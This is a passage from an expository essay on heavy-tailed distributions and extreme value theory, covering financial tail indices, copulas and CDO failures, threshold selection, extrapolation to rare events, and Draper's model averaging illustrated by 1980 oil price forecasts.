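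Larger data sets made the second problem worse. *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* (Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues) used about 40 million five-minute price changes from the 1,000 largest US companies in 1994 and 1995. Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the tails followed power laws with indices of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses. *Non-Lévy Distribution of Commodity Price Fluctuations* (Matia, Amaral and colleagues) returned to commodities with 29 series, including 7,593 daily cotton prices from 1969 to 1999. The average index was 2.9 for gains and 2.7 for losses.

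A tail index near 3 still indicates a heavy tail, but it implies a finite variance. The ordinary central limit theorem then applies to sums of independent changes, which would explain why tails get lighter over longer intervals.

Weron, in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, replied that a measured index of 3 doesn't rule out a stable distribution. Most of these studies use the Hill estimator, which takes the *k* largest observations $X_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge X_{(k)}$ and computes

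$$\hat\alpha=\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}\right)^{-1}$$

Weron simulated 10,000 draws from a stable distribution with α = 1.8, and the estimator gave a tail exponent of 2.8 to 2.9. The tail follows its true slope only at very extreme values, and before that it looks like a steeper power law.

This is a serious objection to the commodity results, because Matia and colleagues typically had only 50 to 200 observations in each tail. It is much weaker against the stock results. When Weron used a million draws and looked only at the most extreme ones, the estimate fell to 1.83. The stock data contained 40 million price changes, so the slope should have flattened towards 1.8 long before 100 standard deviations, but it stayed near 3.

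The index is not always 3, though. *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) cites indices between 2.5 and 4 for different stocks and says the "inverse cubic law" is not a law. *Multivariate Distributions in Non-Stationary Complex Systems II* (2024) combined the 2014 returns of 479 stocks and found an index slightly above 3.

*Financial Return Distributions* describes a mechanism for the power law proposed by Gabaix and colleagues. In their model, trading volume has a tail index of 1.5, and a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its volume. A price change above *x* then requires a volume above a multiple of $x^2$, and the probability of that falls as $(x^2)^{-1.5}=x^{-3}$. If this model is right, it supports extending the power law beyond the largest change observed so far. It also implies that the power law stops somewhere, because nobody can trade more shares than exist.

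### The 25-standard-deviation days

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, said it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often large daily losses should occur under a normal model. With 250 trading days a year, a loss of at least 5 standard deviations is expected about once in 14,000 years. At 8 standard deviations the expected wait is longer than the age of the universe, and at 25 it is $1.3\times10^{135}$ years. Journalists had quoted a figure of once in 100,000 years, which corresponds to only about 5.4 standard deviations.

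The rescaled *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives a 25-standard-deviation loss a chance of 1 in 74,000 per day, or about once in three centuries, so an occasional loss of that size among all the world's funds would be no surprise. Dowd and colleagues dismissed heavy tails as an excuse because the probability would still be negligible if it were $10^{100}$ times larger than under a normal distribution, but a power-law tail like this one raises it by much more than that.

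If days are independent, even the *t* distribution predicts two such losses on consecutive days only once in about 22 million years. It is more likely that the estimated standard deviation was too low. If volatility (the current standard deviation of price changes) had risen to five times the estimate, a "25-standard-deviation" loss was a loss of 5 standard deviations. A fund that measures its losses against a standard deviation from calm months will get absurdly large multiples whenever markets become more volatile.

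After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two partners called the collapse a "10 sigma" event. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Nassim Taleb treats the remark as evidence about the model and applies Bayes' rule. Suppose someone starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the normal model over the *t* distribution. A loss beyond 10 standard deviations has a probability of $7.6\times10^{-24}$ under the normal and about $2.1\times10^{-4}$ under the *t*, so the odds after such a loss should be about 27 trillion to one against the normal. This comparison includes only two models with a known standard deviation. A normal model with a larger standard deviation could also have explained the loss better than the original one.

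However, correcting the standard deviation doesn't always fix the normal model. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) fits a normal distribution to 2,013 daily returns on the Dow from 2015 to 2022, a period that includes the crash of March 2020. The standard deviation is 1.187%. Under this model, a one-day fall of 15% is 12.7 standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about 1 in $2\times10^{36}$. A *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance gives a probability of 1 in 9,600, or about once in four decades. The Dow fell by more than 22% in one day in October 1987.

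### Joint extremes and the Gaussian copula

Investors also need to know how likely many of their holdings are to fail together. A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. To use the Gaussian copula, an analyst converts each outcome to its percentile, replaces the percentile with the matching value of a standard normal variable, and assumes that the resulting variables are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Each outcome can still have a heavy tail, because the normal assumption applies only to how the outcomes move together. But that assumption greatly affects the estimated probability of extreme outcomes occurring together.

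Suppose that one of the two normal variables, $Z_2$, equals some high value *z*. The other, $Z_1$, then has mean ρ*z* and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. To reach *z* as well, it must exceed its own mean by

$$\frac{z-\rho z}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}=z\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}$$

standard deviations. This distance grows with *z*, so for any correlation below 1 the chance of a joint extreme, given that one variable is extreme, falls to zero. In the limit the extremes are independent. With ρ = 0.5, if one variable is in its worst 5%, the other is in its worst 5% with a chance of 24%. For the worst 1% the figure is 13%, and for the worst 0.1% it is 5%.

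A *t* copula instead divides both normal variables by the same random number, so both become extreme together when that number is small. With 3 degrees of freedom and the same ρ, the chance that one holding has an extreme loss when the other does levels off at 31% as the loss threshold rises. Two analysts could easily agree about ordinary days and each individual holding, yet differ by a factor of six or more on the probability of extreme losses in both.

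David Li proposed the Gaussian copula for loan defaults in 2000, and rating agencies adopted models of this kind for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These securities pool the income from many debts, often mortgages, and pay their holders in order of seniority. The senior holders lose money only if a large share of the pool defaults at once. Standard & Poor's estimated a 0.12% chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years. About 28% of them did, more than 200 times the forecast, according to the agency's figures as reported in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

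The models may have predicted too few defaults partly because of their inputs, since a Gaussian copula with different inputs would have predicted far more. In a large pool of mortgages that each have a 5% chance of default and depend on one shared economic factor, raising the correlation between them from 0.05 to 0.3 increases the share that defaults in a one-in-a-thousand downturn from 16% to 52%. Analysts had estimated default rates and correlations mostly from years of rising house prices, so they were also applying one regime's parameters to another. The defaults alone don't show how much of the error came from the shape of the copula.

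### Taleb on small samples

Heavy tails also make the parameters of a model harder to estimate. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how quickly averaging reduces error. Let $S_n$ be the sum of *n* independent draws, and let $M(n)$ be the average absolute distance between $S_n$ and its mean. He defines κ by

$$\frac{M(n)}{M(1)}=n^{1/(2-\kappa)}$$

For the normal distribution, κ is 0 and $M(n)$ grows as $\sqrt n$. If κ were 1, $M(n)$ would grow as fast as $n$, and averaging many draws would be no better than taking one.

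Taleb calculates that it takes 120 draws from a *t* distribution with 3 degrees of freedom to estimate a mean as well as with 30 draws from a normal distribution. For a one-sided Pareto distribution (a pure power law above some minimum) with the same tail index of 3, he gets 543. Both distributions have a finite variance, so he concludes that a finite variance does not guarantee that ordinary statistical methods will work.

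Taleb's approximate formula overstates how many draws are needed. He defines this as the number that brings the average absolute error of the mean down to its level for 30 normal draws, when all the distributions start with the same average absolute deviation. That error can never exceed $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so 74 draws are enough for the *t* and 114 for the Pareto. The κ values in his table imply even fewer, about 44 and 61.

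Still, the argument is much stronger for the variance. When the tail index is 3, the squared deviations have a tail index of 1.5 and therefore infinite variance. The error in the sample variance then shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Small errors in the standard deviation also cause large errors in tail probabilities. If the true standard deviation is 20% above the estimate, the chance of exceeding five estimated standard deviations is about 50 times the chance under a normal model with the estimated standard deviation.

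Lower tail indices make even the mean hard to estimate. Taleb links the "80/20" rule, where a fifth of the people hold four-fifths of the wealth, to an index of about 1.14. At that index, the error of an average falls roughly as $n^{-0.12}$, so halving it takes around 280 times as much data. The average size of wars is similarly hard to estimate.

### A heavy tail is also an assumption

Someone who replaces a normal tail with a power law is still making a claim about data that nobody has seen. If samples are too small to estimate a variance, as *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) argues, they are probably also too small to estimate a tail index. The paper applies the Hill estimator to 10,000 draws from a distribution with an exponential tail, and the estimates suggest a very heavy tail even though the data do not follow a power law. The estimator assumes a power law and finds the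 best index for it, and Rojo and Ott (2010) warn in *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* that its output does not show when this assumption is false.

Heyde and Kou (2004) concluded that distinguishing power-law tails from exponential ones may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of observations. According to Rojo and Ott, this is mainly because a distribution with an exponential tail can have larger extreme values than one with a power-law tail until very far into the tail.

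Other results look much more encouraging. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) compares eight tests of an exponential distribution against a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.35 (a tail index of about 2.9). The tests detected the Pareto tail in 71% to 84% of samples of 100, and in 91% to 98% of samples of 200. But these samples came entirely from an exact Pareto distribution. In practice, only the largest few percent of a record may follow a power law, so a hundred such observations might take thousands of days to collect. The tests also compared the Pareto distribution only with an exact exponential, whereas an analyst has to consider every distribution with a light tail.

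Changing variance is the most important rival explanation. Suppose that returns are normal every day, with a standard deviation of 0.7 on nine days in ten and 2.36 on the rest. The overall variance is 1, and the mixture is very hard to distinguish from the *t* distribution until far into the tail.

| Model (variance 1) | Within 1 standard deviation | Above 2 | Above 5 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
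| Normal | 68% | 2.3% | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in $10^{23}$ |
| Mixture of two normals | 79% | 2.2% | 1 in 580 | 1 in 850,000 |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 82% | 2.0% | 1 in 620 | 1 in 4,800 |

A changing variance can itself produce heavy tails. The *t* distribution, for example, is a mixture of normals with different variances. The heaviness of the tail depends on how large the variance can become. If the variance has a power-law tail of index α/2, the outcomes have a power-law tail of index α. If the variance has an upper limit, the tail of the outcomes eventually falls as fast as that of the normal with the largest variance.

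The order of the observations, which a histogram omits, provides some evidence. Large returns cluster in real markets, whereas large values in independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution arrive at random. Matia and colleagues found that commodity returns were uncorrelated after about three days, while the correlations between their absolute sizes decayed much more slowly, as a power law. This is strong evidence that volatility changes and persists. An analyst can divide each return by an estimate of volatility from the preceding days. If the rescaled returns look normal, changing variance accounts for the heavy tail within the observed range, and the forecast for tomorrow should depend on today's volatility. If the rescaled returns still have heavy tails, changing variance doesn't fully account for them.

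A normal model also fits returns better over longer intervals, since independent returns with finite variance should be closer to normal over a month than over a day. Persistent volatility slows this convergence because volatile days then tend to fall in the same month, as do calm ones.

Neither check determines how large the variance might become in future. Forty years of independent daily returns from the *t* distribution in the table would include about four days beyond 10 standard deviations, while the mixture would most likely produce none. A record that long could therefore rule out this mixture. But the analyst could add a third component with a larger standard deviation, and the two models would then disagree only about more extreme returns.

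Mandelbrot rejected mixtures of normals because one has to keep adding components to match the data, and the model loses its simplicity. This is a fair objection to a model that has to be revised after every crash, but it doesn't show that a power law will hold beyond the largest crash so far. Showing that requires either a reason to trust the process behind the data or a more general result about tails.

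## Extreme value theory as a rule for extending the tail

A general result about tails resembles the central limit theorem. For almost any distribution of the individual observations, the distribution of the largest of many independent observations approaches one of a small family of shapes, and so does the distribution of the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold. An analyst who uses this result doesn't need to know the whole distribution. A single number, the shape parameter γ, determines the type of tail, and the analyst can estimate it from the largest observations in a record.

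### Two limit theorems

Let $M_n$ be the largest of *n* independent draws from one distribution, such as the highest level of a river in *n* days (ignoring for now that neighbouring days are related). $M_n$ tends to grow with *n*, so one has to shift and rescale it, as with a sum. Suppose that for some constants $a_n>0$ and $b_n$ the rescaled maximum $(M_n-b_n)/a_n$ approaches a limiting distribution that isn't a single point. Fisher and Tippett found in 1928, and Gnedenko proved in 1943, that with a suitable choice of constants the limit must be

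$$G_\gamma(x)=\exp\left\{-(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}\right\},\qquad 1+\gamma x>0$$

for some γ. When γ = 0 the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-x})$. This family is the generalised extreme value distribution.

In the 1970s Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved a companion result for exceedances. Under the same conditions, if *u* is a high enough threshold,

$$P(X-u>x\mid X>u)\;\approx\;\left(1+\gamma\,\frac{x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

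This is the generalised Pareto distribution. Its scale σ depends on the threshold, and γ is the same number as before. The two theorems are closely connected. The maximum of *n* draws is below *x* exactly when all *n* draws are, and the probability of this is $[1-\bar F(x)]^n\approx e^{-n\bar F(x)}$ when the tail probability $\bar F(x)$ is small. Replacing $\bar F$ with a generalised Pareto tail gives the generalised extreme value distribution.

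If γ is positive, the tail is a power law with index α = 1/γ, so the stock returns with an index near 3 have a γ of about 1/3. If γ is 0, the excesses over a high threshold are roughly exponential. This case includes the normal, exponential and log-normal distributions, although their tails differ a great deal in practice. If γ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit σ/|γ| above the threshold.

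The generalised Pareto distribution is useful for extrapolation because it keeps its form as the threshold rises. If the excesses over *u* follow it exactly, then for a higher threshold *v*

$$P(X-v>y\mid X>v)=\frac{\left(1+\gamma\frac{v+y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}}{\left(1+\gamma\frac{v-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}}=\left(1+\frac{\gamma y}{\sigma+\gamma(v-u)}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

Raising the threshold from *u* to *v* changes the scale to σ + γ(*v* − *u*) but leaves γ the same. So moderately large observations, of which there may be a hundred, provide information about γ for much larger ones.

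A large majority of well-known distributions meet the conditions of the theorems (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*). However, some distributions with tails heavier than any power law have no limit of this kind (de Valk, 2013, *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*).

### From a threshold to a rare level

Suppose a hydrologist has *n* days of river levels. The usual procedure is to choose a threshold *u*, take the *k* days that exceed it, and fit σ and γ to the *k* excesses by maximum likelihood. The estimated chance of exceeding *u* + *x* on a given day is then *k*/*n* times the generalised Pareto tail. Setting this equal to a target probability *p* and solving for *x* gives

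$$x_p=\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left(d^{\,\gamma}-1\right),\qquad d=\frac{k}{np}$$

or $x_p=\sigma\ln d$ when γ = 0. The number *d* measures how far the extrapolation goes, because the target level is *d* times rarer than the threshold.

Suppose the river exceeds the threshold on 1% of days and the scale is 1 metre. The table gives the height above the threshold, in metres, that the river exceeds once in 10,000 days (27 years) and once in 100 million days (about 274,000 years).

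| γ | Upper limit | Once in 10,000 days (*d* = 100) | Once in 100 million days (*d* = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 0 | none | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.25 | none | 8.6 | 122 |

At 27 years, the largest answer is less than three times the smallest, and a cautious engineer might build for the largest. At 274,000 years, the largest is 26 times the smallest. It is 122 metres, which a river can't rise on an ordinary flood plain. Long before that, the water would spread out and the process that produced the smaller floods would no longer apply.

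The disagreement looks worse when one starts with a height and calculates the probability of exceeding it. The river tops a wall 8.6 metres above the threshold once in 27 years if γ = 0.25, about once in 1,600 years if γ = 0, and never if γ = −0.2.

### What a small error in γ costs

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the large-sample variance of the maximum likelihood estimate of γ as (1 + γ)²/*k*, where *k* is the number of exceedances. A 27-year daily record with a 1% threshold has about 100 exceedances. If the true γ is 0.25, the standard error is 0.125, so a 95% interval for γ would run from about 0, which corresponds to an exponential tail, to about 0.5, where a power-law tail begins to have infinite variance.

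Moving γ down or up by one standard error, with the scale held fixed, changes the once-in-10,000-days level from 8.6 metres to 6.2 or 12.3, and the once-in-100-million-days level from 122 metres to 37 or 472. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 625 exceedances, or 171 years of daily records. Even an error of that size, such as using 0.30 in place of 0.25, raises the once-in-10,000-days level by 15% and the once-in-100-million-days level by 69%.

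In a real fit, the errors in σ and γ tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel, so estimates of moderately rare levels are steadier than these figures suggest. The cancellation helps less as *d* grows, because γ is an exponent and σ is a multiplier. For a power-law tail and a large *d*, the level is roughly $(\sigma/\gamma)\,d^{\gamma}$, and an error of δ in γ multiplies the level by about $d^{\delta}$. This is why the relative error grows in proportion to $\ln d/\sqrt k$, a rate that *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) gives for problems with a fixed number of inputs.

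The logarithm makes long-range prediction more feasible than it might seem. In *Effect of extrapolation on coverage accuracy of prediction intervals*, Hall, Peng and Tajvidi (2002) studied how long extrapolation, for example using ten years of data to forecast the next 20 to 30, affects a prediction interval's coverage, the chance that it contains the future value. They examined approximate models, where misspecification interacts with the extrapolation, and accurate models fitted by an approximate method. In both cases, they showed that one can predict "exponentially far into the future" without serious error.

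The error formula gives some idea of how this is possible, because $\ln d/\sqrt k$ stays constant when *k* quadruples and *d* is squared. An analyst with enough data to extrapolate to events 100 times rarer than the threshold would need only four times as many exceedances to reach events 10,000 times rarer. But Hall and colleagues proved their result for power-law tails, so it doesn't help someone who is unsure whether the tail is a power law. Their example is also a fairly modest extrapolation, since the largest value in 30 years is typically only about three times rarer than the largest in ten.

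### Choosing the threshold

The fit depends on the threshold, and there is no correct choice. If it is too low, the sample includes ordinary observations that the limit theorem doesn't describe, which biases γ. If it is too high, few exceedances remain. A common check is to plot the average excess over *v* against *v*. For a generalised Pareto tail with γ below 1, this average is

$$E(X-v\mid X>v)=\frac{\sigma+\gamma(v-u)}{1-\gamma}$$

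so the plot should be a straight line above a suitable threshold. Another check is to refit the model at many thresholds and look for the point above which γ stops changing. Both plots are hard to read, because the right-hand end, where the theory should work best, rests on a handful of observations.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and found none that was best for every distribution. They illustrate this with summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, a record that includes 3,311 days with more than 2 mm. Their candidate thresholds range from 13.6 mm, with 663 exceedances, to 65.5 mm, with 17. The plot of average excess seems to settle only towards 50 mm, but an automated version of the method gives 13.6 mm. A rule based on the Hill estimator gives 47.6 mm, and a test based on the gaps between exceedances accepts anything above 25 mm. A Bayesian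 check rejects every threshold or accepts the lowest, depending on the statistic used.

The choice affected the answer less than this disagreement suggests. With maximum likelihood, the estimate of γ varied with the threshold, but the estimated 100-year rainfall hardly changed. With the Hill estimator, the 100-year estimate rose steadily as the threshold fell. For γ = 0.25 and 100 exceedances, the Hill estimator's standard error is 0.025, a fifth of that for maximum likelihood. It is more precise because it relies on the tail being a power law, which may not be true of the Padova rain.

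In their simulations, Belzile and Davison also considered a hypothetical analyst who knew the true value and chose the threshold whose estimate came closest to it. For a level that one observation in a thousand exceeds, this threshold usually had 10% to 13% of the data above it. They concluded that random variation in the estimates matters as much as the choice of threshold.

Analysts often report an interval as if the threshold had been known in advance. According to *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023), this can be misleading because the interval leaves out the uncertainty about the threshold. The paper proposes a double bootstrap, which repeats the threshold selection on resampled data and carries the variation through to the estimated levels.

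Counting exceedances can also overstate the evidence. A flood that lasts four days produces four exceedances from one event. If 100 exceedances come from 25 floods, the standard error for γ = 0.25 may be closer to 0.25 than to 0.125. Hydrologists originally dealt with this by keeping only the peak of each flood.

### Slow convergence

The limit theorems describe what happens as the threshold rises indefinitely, but a real threshold may be far too low for them to apply. The normal distribution is the best-known example of this problem. Belzile and Davison note that its γ is 0 in the limit but negative "for all practical purposes", and that fitting the model to normal data will give a negative estimate.

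They give a formula for the effective γ at a finite threshold. Let $r(x)=\bar F(x)/f(x)$, where *f* is the density. The scale at threshold *u* is *r*(*u*), and the effective γ is the slope *r*′(*u*). For a standard normal distribution and a threshold that 1% of observations exceed, the scale is 0.375 and γ is −0.13. At a one-in-a-million threshold, γ is still −0.04.

Neither the limiting value nor the effective value correctly extends the normal tail from the 1% threshold, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the results in the same units.

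| | Exceeded 1 time in 10,000 | Exceeded 1 time in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| True normal distribution | 3.72 | 5.61 |
| Generalised Pareto, γ = 0 | 4.05 | 7.51 |
| Generalised Pareto, γ = −0.13 | 3.63 | 4.77 |

The effective value works well at short range, with an error of about 2%. But it implies an upper limit of 5.28 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 15 million draws. A fit can therefore pass every check on the data and still assign zero probability to events that can happen. Belzile and Davison don't find slow convergence very worrying in itself, because the extrapolation only has to be useful at the levels an application needs. That seems right for a once-in-10,000 event, but it offers little reassurance about the last column.

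De Valk makes the general version of this criticism. The limit theorem gives accuracy for a fixed *d* as the threshold rises. Designers of sea defences and offshore structures need levels far rarer than anything in the record, so *d* is very large and the theorem alone is "of limited value". He shows that the approximation still holds in a weak sense for power-law tails, because the relative error in the logarithm of the level vanishes. It fails for the normal and log-normal distributions.

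His alternative assumes that the tail behaves regularly on a logarithmic scale. Going from a 1% event to a one-in-100-million event divides the probability by a million but multiplies its logarithm only by four, so the extrapolation covers a much shorter distance. This assumption allows normal, log-normal and power-law tails, among others, but excludes tails with a negative γ. The guarantee is weaker because it applies to the logarithm of the probability. At one in 100 million, a 10% error in the logarithm changes the probability by a factor of about six.

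### Extending a relation to new inputs

The theory described so far covers rarer outcomes under the same conditions, but the O-ring engineers had to predict damage at a new temperature. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) uses extreme value theory for this kind of problem. The goal is to predict the median of a response *Y* at an input *x* more extreme than nearly all those in the data.

Their method first replaces each variable by a measure of how rare its value is. They estimate the distribution of *X* from the observed frequencies in the middle and from generalised Pareto fits in the tails, and do the same for *Y*. They then convert each value to the equally rare value of a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on each side. An input that is exceeded with probability *p* (below one half) becomes $x^*=\ln\frac{1}{2p}$, so making it ten times rarer always adds 2.3. On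 this scale they assume that, for large $x^*$,

$$\text{median}(Y^*\mid X^*=x^*)\;\approx\; a\,x^*+b\,(x^*)^{\beta}$$

with *a* between −1 and 1 and β at least 0 and below 1. In practice they set β to 0, which leaves a straight line. They fit the line near the edge of the data, extend it to the new input, and convert the result back to the original units.

If there is no noise and *Y* always increases with *X*, the one-in-10,000 input produces the one-in-10,000 response. The straight line $Y^*=X^*$ then holds exactly, whatever the curve relating *Y* to *X*. The curve's steepness shows up in the tail of *Y*. For example, if *Y* = *X*³ and *X* has a power-law tail with index 3, then *Y* has a tail with index 1. An input 1,000 times rarer is 10 times larger, and its response is 1,000 times larger. Both factors come from the fitted tails, so nobody has to guess that the relation is cubic.

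Noise changes the line but often leaves it straight. If *X* and the noise are both normal and the relation is linear, the slope *a* is the share of the variance of *Y* that comes from *X*. But if the noise has a heavier tail than the signal, the most extreme responses come mainly from noise, and the tail of *Y* contains little information about the curve.

Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error goes to zero as the threshold rises, for all inputs between the threshold and a distance limit. Under the basic conditions, inputs at this limit can be rarer than the threshold by any fixed factor, such as 100, but the factor can't grow as the threshold rises. If the tails of both *X* and *Y* approach the generalised Pareto form quickly enough, there is no distance limit. The normal distribution converges too slowly to qualify. The guarantee covers only relative error, so a prediction within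 5% of a true median of a million could still be off by 50,000. It also applies only to the approximation itself and doesn't include error from estimating the tails and the line.

They tested progression on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations, with heavy-tailed inputs and normal noise, and made predictions at inputs so extreme that only one draw in 100,000 would lie beyond them. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted a constant outside the data. A version that fits local straight lines did better but couldn't follow a quadratic or cubic curve. Progression followed both, although it made the quadratic too steep. It performed about as well as engression, a rival method that makes a different assumption about noise. With two inputs, progression had the smallest errors under every shift they tried. With five inputs and a relation that violated its assumptions, it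 still beat the ordinary random forest, but engression did better on some shifts.

These results are encouraging for curves that behave like a power of *x* far out, as all three single-input test curves do. They don't help with a relation that changes beyond the data. The method assumes that the response at a given input has the same distribution in the old data and the new case, and that the line near the edge of the data continues beyond it. If rubber stiffens abruptly at 40°F, data from warmer launches won't show it, even on the Laplace scale. Fitting a tail to the coldest few of 23 launches would also be very hard.

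Carcaiso, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation of extreme covariates in generalized additive regression using extreme-value theory*, extend the same idea to additive regression, which predicts a response from a sum of smooth curves, one for each input. They keep the usual curves where data are plentiful and blend them into a relation that, after transformation, is linear for extreme inputs. They also handle yes-or-no outcomes by assuming that a hidden continuous variable underlies them. They apply the method to the occurrence and size of large wildfires in Europe from 2008 to 2023, where weather more extreme than any in the record is a concern.

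### Several extremes at once

For two or more variables, no single formula with a few parameters covers every possible tail. The main distinction is whether extremes continue to occur together as they become rarer. The usual measure is

$$\chi=\lim_{q\to1}\frac{P(\text{both variables exceed their } q\text{-quantiles})}{1-q}$$

which is the limiting chance that one variable is extreme given that the other is. The Gaussian copula has χ = 0 for any correlation below 1, and the *t* copula in the earlier example has χ = 0.31.

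Engelke and colleagues explain that when χ is positive, an analyst can often estimate the probability of a remote joint event by moving the event closer to the data. The analyst first converts each variable to a power law with index 1. An event ten times closer is then about ten times as likely, so the analyst counts how often the closer event has happened and divides by ten. The same regularity helps with classification, because far from the centre the best prediction may depend on the direction of the inputs but not on their size.

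The rule fails badly when χ is 0. Under a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.5, both variables are in their worst 5% about 1.2% of the time. Dividing that by 50 predicts that both will be in their worst 0.1% about 0.024% of the time, nearly five times the correct figure. Other models exist for this case, but the analyst has to decide whether χ is 0 without observing it, because χ is a limit and any record is finite.

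### When the process behind the tail changes

Engelke and colleagues state that their framework assumes the old data and the new cases come from the same distribution. The limit theorems do not cover changes in the distribution caused by a dam, a warmer climate or a new kind of storm. Analysts can let the parameters depend on conditions such as greenhouse gas levels, but they must then assume that this dependence continues.

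The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest is a difficult case for this rule. Earlier researchers had fitted generalised extreme value distributions to temperatures from before 2021, allowing for climate change, and obtained negative values of γ. Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) report in *Explaining the unexplainable* that the observed temperatures across much of the region exceeded the fitted upper limits, which means the models had given the event a probability of zero.

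When one team added the 2021 temperatures to the data, the fit became significantly worse at many stations. The team took this as a sign that those temperatures came from a different distribution. That is possible, because unusual weather had heated the air before it reached the region. But the same result could occur if the fitted tail had already been wrong, as with the normal distribution and its false limit of 5.28 standard deviations. Short records make such errors likely. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record* (Zeder et al., 2023) found that fits to short temperature records generally underestimate high levels and make rare heatwaves look rarer than they are, and that this bias has grown in recent decades as the climate has changed.

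Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model that combined 438 stations. It accounted for a single heatwave affecting many stations together, and it included drought and ocean conditions as well as greenhouse gases. When the model was fitted only to data up to 2020, its central estimates of the upper limits were above more than 96% of the 2021 station highs. However, they built the model after the heatwave, and its drought measure is a June-to-August average that nobody could have known in June. An upper limit above the observed temperature also shows only that the model gives the event a probability above zero, which may still be far too low.

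## The case for more general models

An analyst can respond to a failed prediction, like that for the 2021 heatwave, by using a more general model, since error bars computed within a single form don't account for the chance that the form is wrong. People who favour more general models want a family of models large enough to include whatever might be true, so that they can use the evidence to choose among its members.

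### Averaging over structures

Draper divides a model into its parameters θ and a structure *S*, which contains the assumptions about form, such as the shape of the error distribution or whether a curve is linear or quadratic. If *x* stands for the data and *y* for the unknown quantity, the prediction averages over both parts:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_i p(S_i\mid x)\int p(y\mid x,\theta_i,S_i)\,p(\theta_i\mid x,S_i)\,d\theta_i$$

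The integral is the ordinary prediction under one structure, $S_i$. Its weight, $p(S_i\mid x)$, is proportional to the analyst's prior probability for that structure times the probability of the data under it.

Most analysts instead search for the best structure and then proceed as if they had known it all along, which amounts to giving it a weight of 1. Draper cites a 1991 simulation by J. L. Adams that shows how misleading this can be. Adams tried 114 strategies for building a regression on data in which the outcome was unrelated to the predictors. The average p-value should have been 0.5, but every strategy that used a standard automatic method to select variables produced an average below 0.01.

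Averaging also shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of structure. If structure *i* has weight $\pi_i$ and predicts a mean $\mu_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the weighted mean, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y\mid x)=\sum_i\pi_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i\pi_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

The second term is the disagreement between structures. An analyst who keeps only one structure sets it to zero.

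Draper shows why including every possible model fails even for a sequence of *n* yes-or-no outcomes. A fully general model needs a probability for each of the $2^n$ possible sequences. For ten outcomes, that requires 1,023 free parameters, whereas a model of independent trials with a constant chance of success requires one. The number of unknowns grows exponentially with *n*, far faster than the evidence, so the prior probabilities keep affecting the conclusions however long the sequence becomes.

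He therefore advises starting from one good model and expanding it where its assumptions are most doubtful. A new structure is worth adding if it would be reasonably probable given the data and would change the prediction substantially. Leaving out a structure is risky because that gives it a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this principle Cromwell's rule.

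Measurements of the speed of light are a good example of an expansion that was needed. About every 20 years, physicists accepted a new value that was inconsistent with the previous error bars. Those error bars came from a model in which each measurement equals the true value plus independent random error. The expanded model adds a bias $b_i$ shared by all measurements in experiment *i*:

$$x_{ij}=\mu+b_i+e_{ij}$$

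If the biases have variance τ² and the random errors have variance σ², the average of *n* measurements from one experiment has variance τ² + σ²/*n*. Repeating the measurement on the same apparatus reduces only the σ²/*n* term.

### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University assembled 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and economic growth. Their report focused on a "reference" scenario and concluded that most of the uncertainty was about how fast prices would rise, not whether they would. Under this scenario, the ten models' average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies worldwide invested $500 billion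 based on forecasts like these.

Draper redid the forecast using information available in 1980. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and the other 11 scenarios 0.04 or 0.08 each, and he weighted the ten models equally. The forum hadn't estimated how far prices might differ from each model's forecast, so he added an error with a standard deviation of 25% of the forecast. The new distribution had a mean of $46 and a 90% interval of $20 to $92. About 40% of its variance came from differences between scenarios, 40% from differences between models, and 20% from the added forecast error. The original interval had covered only differences between models within one scenario.

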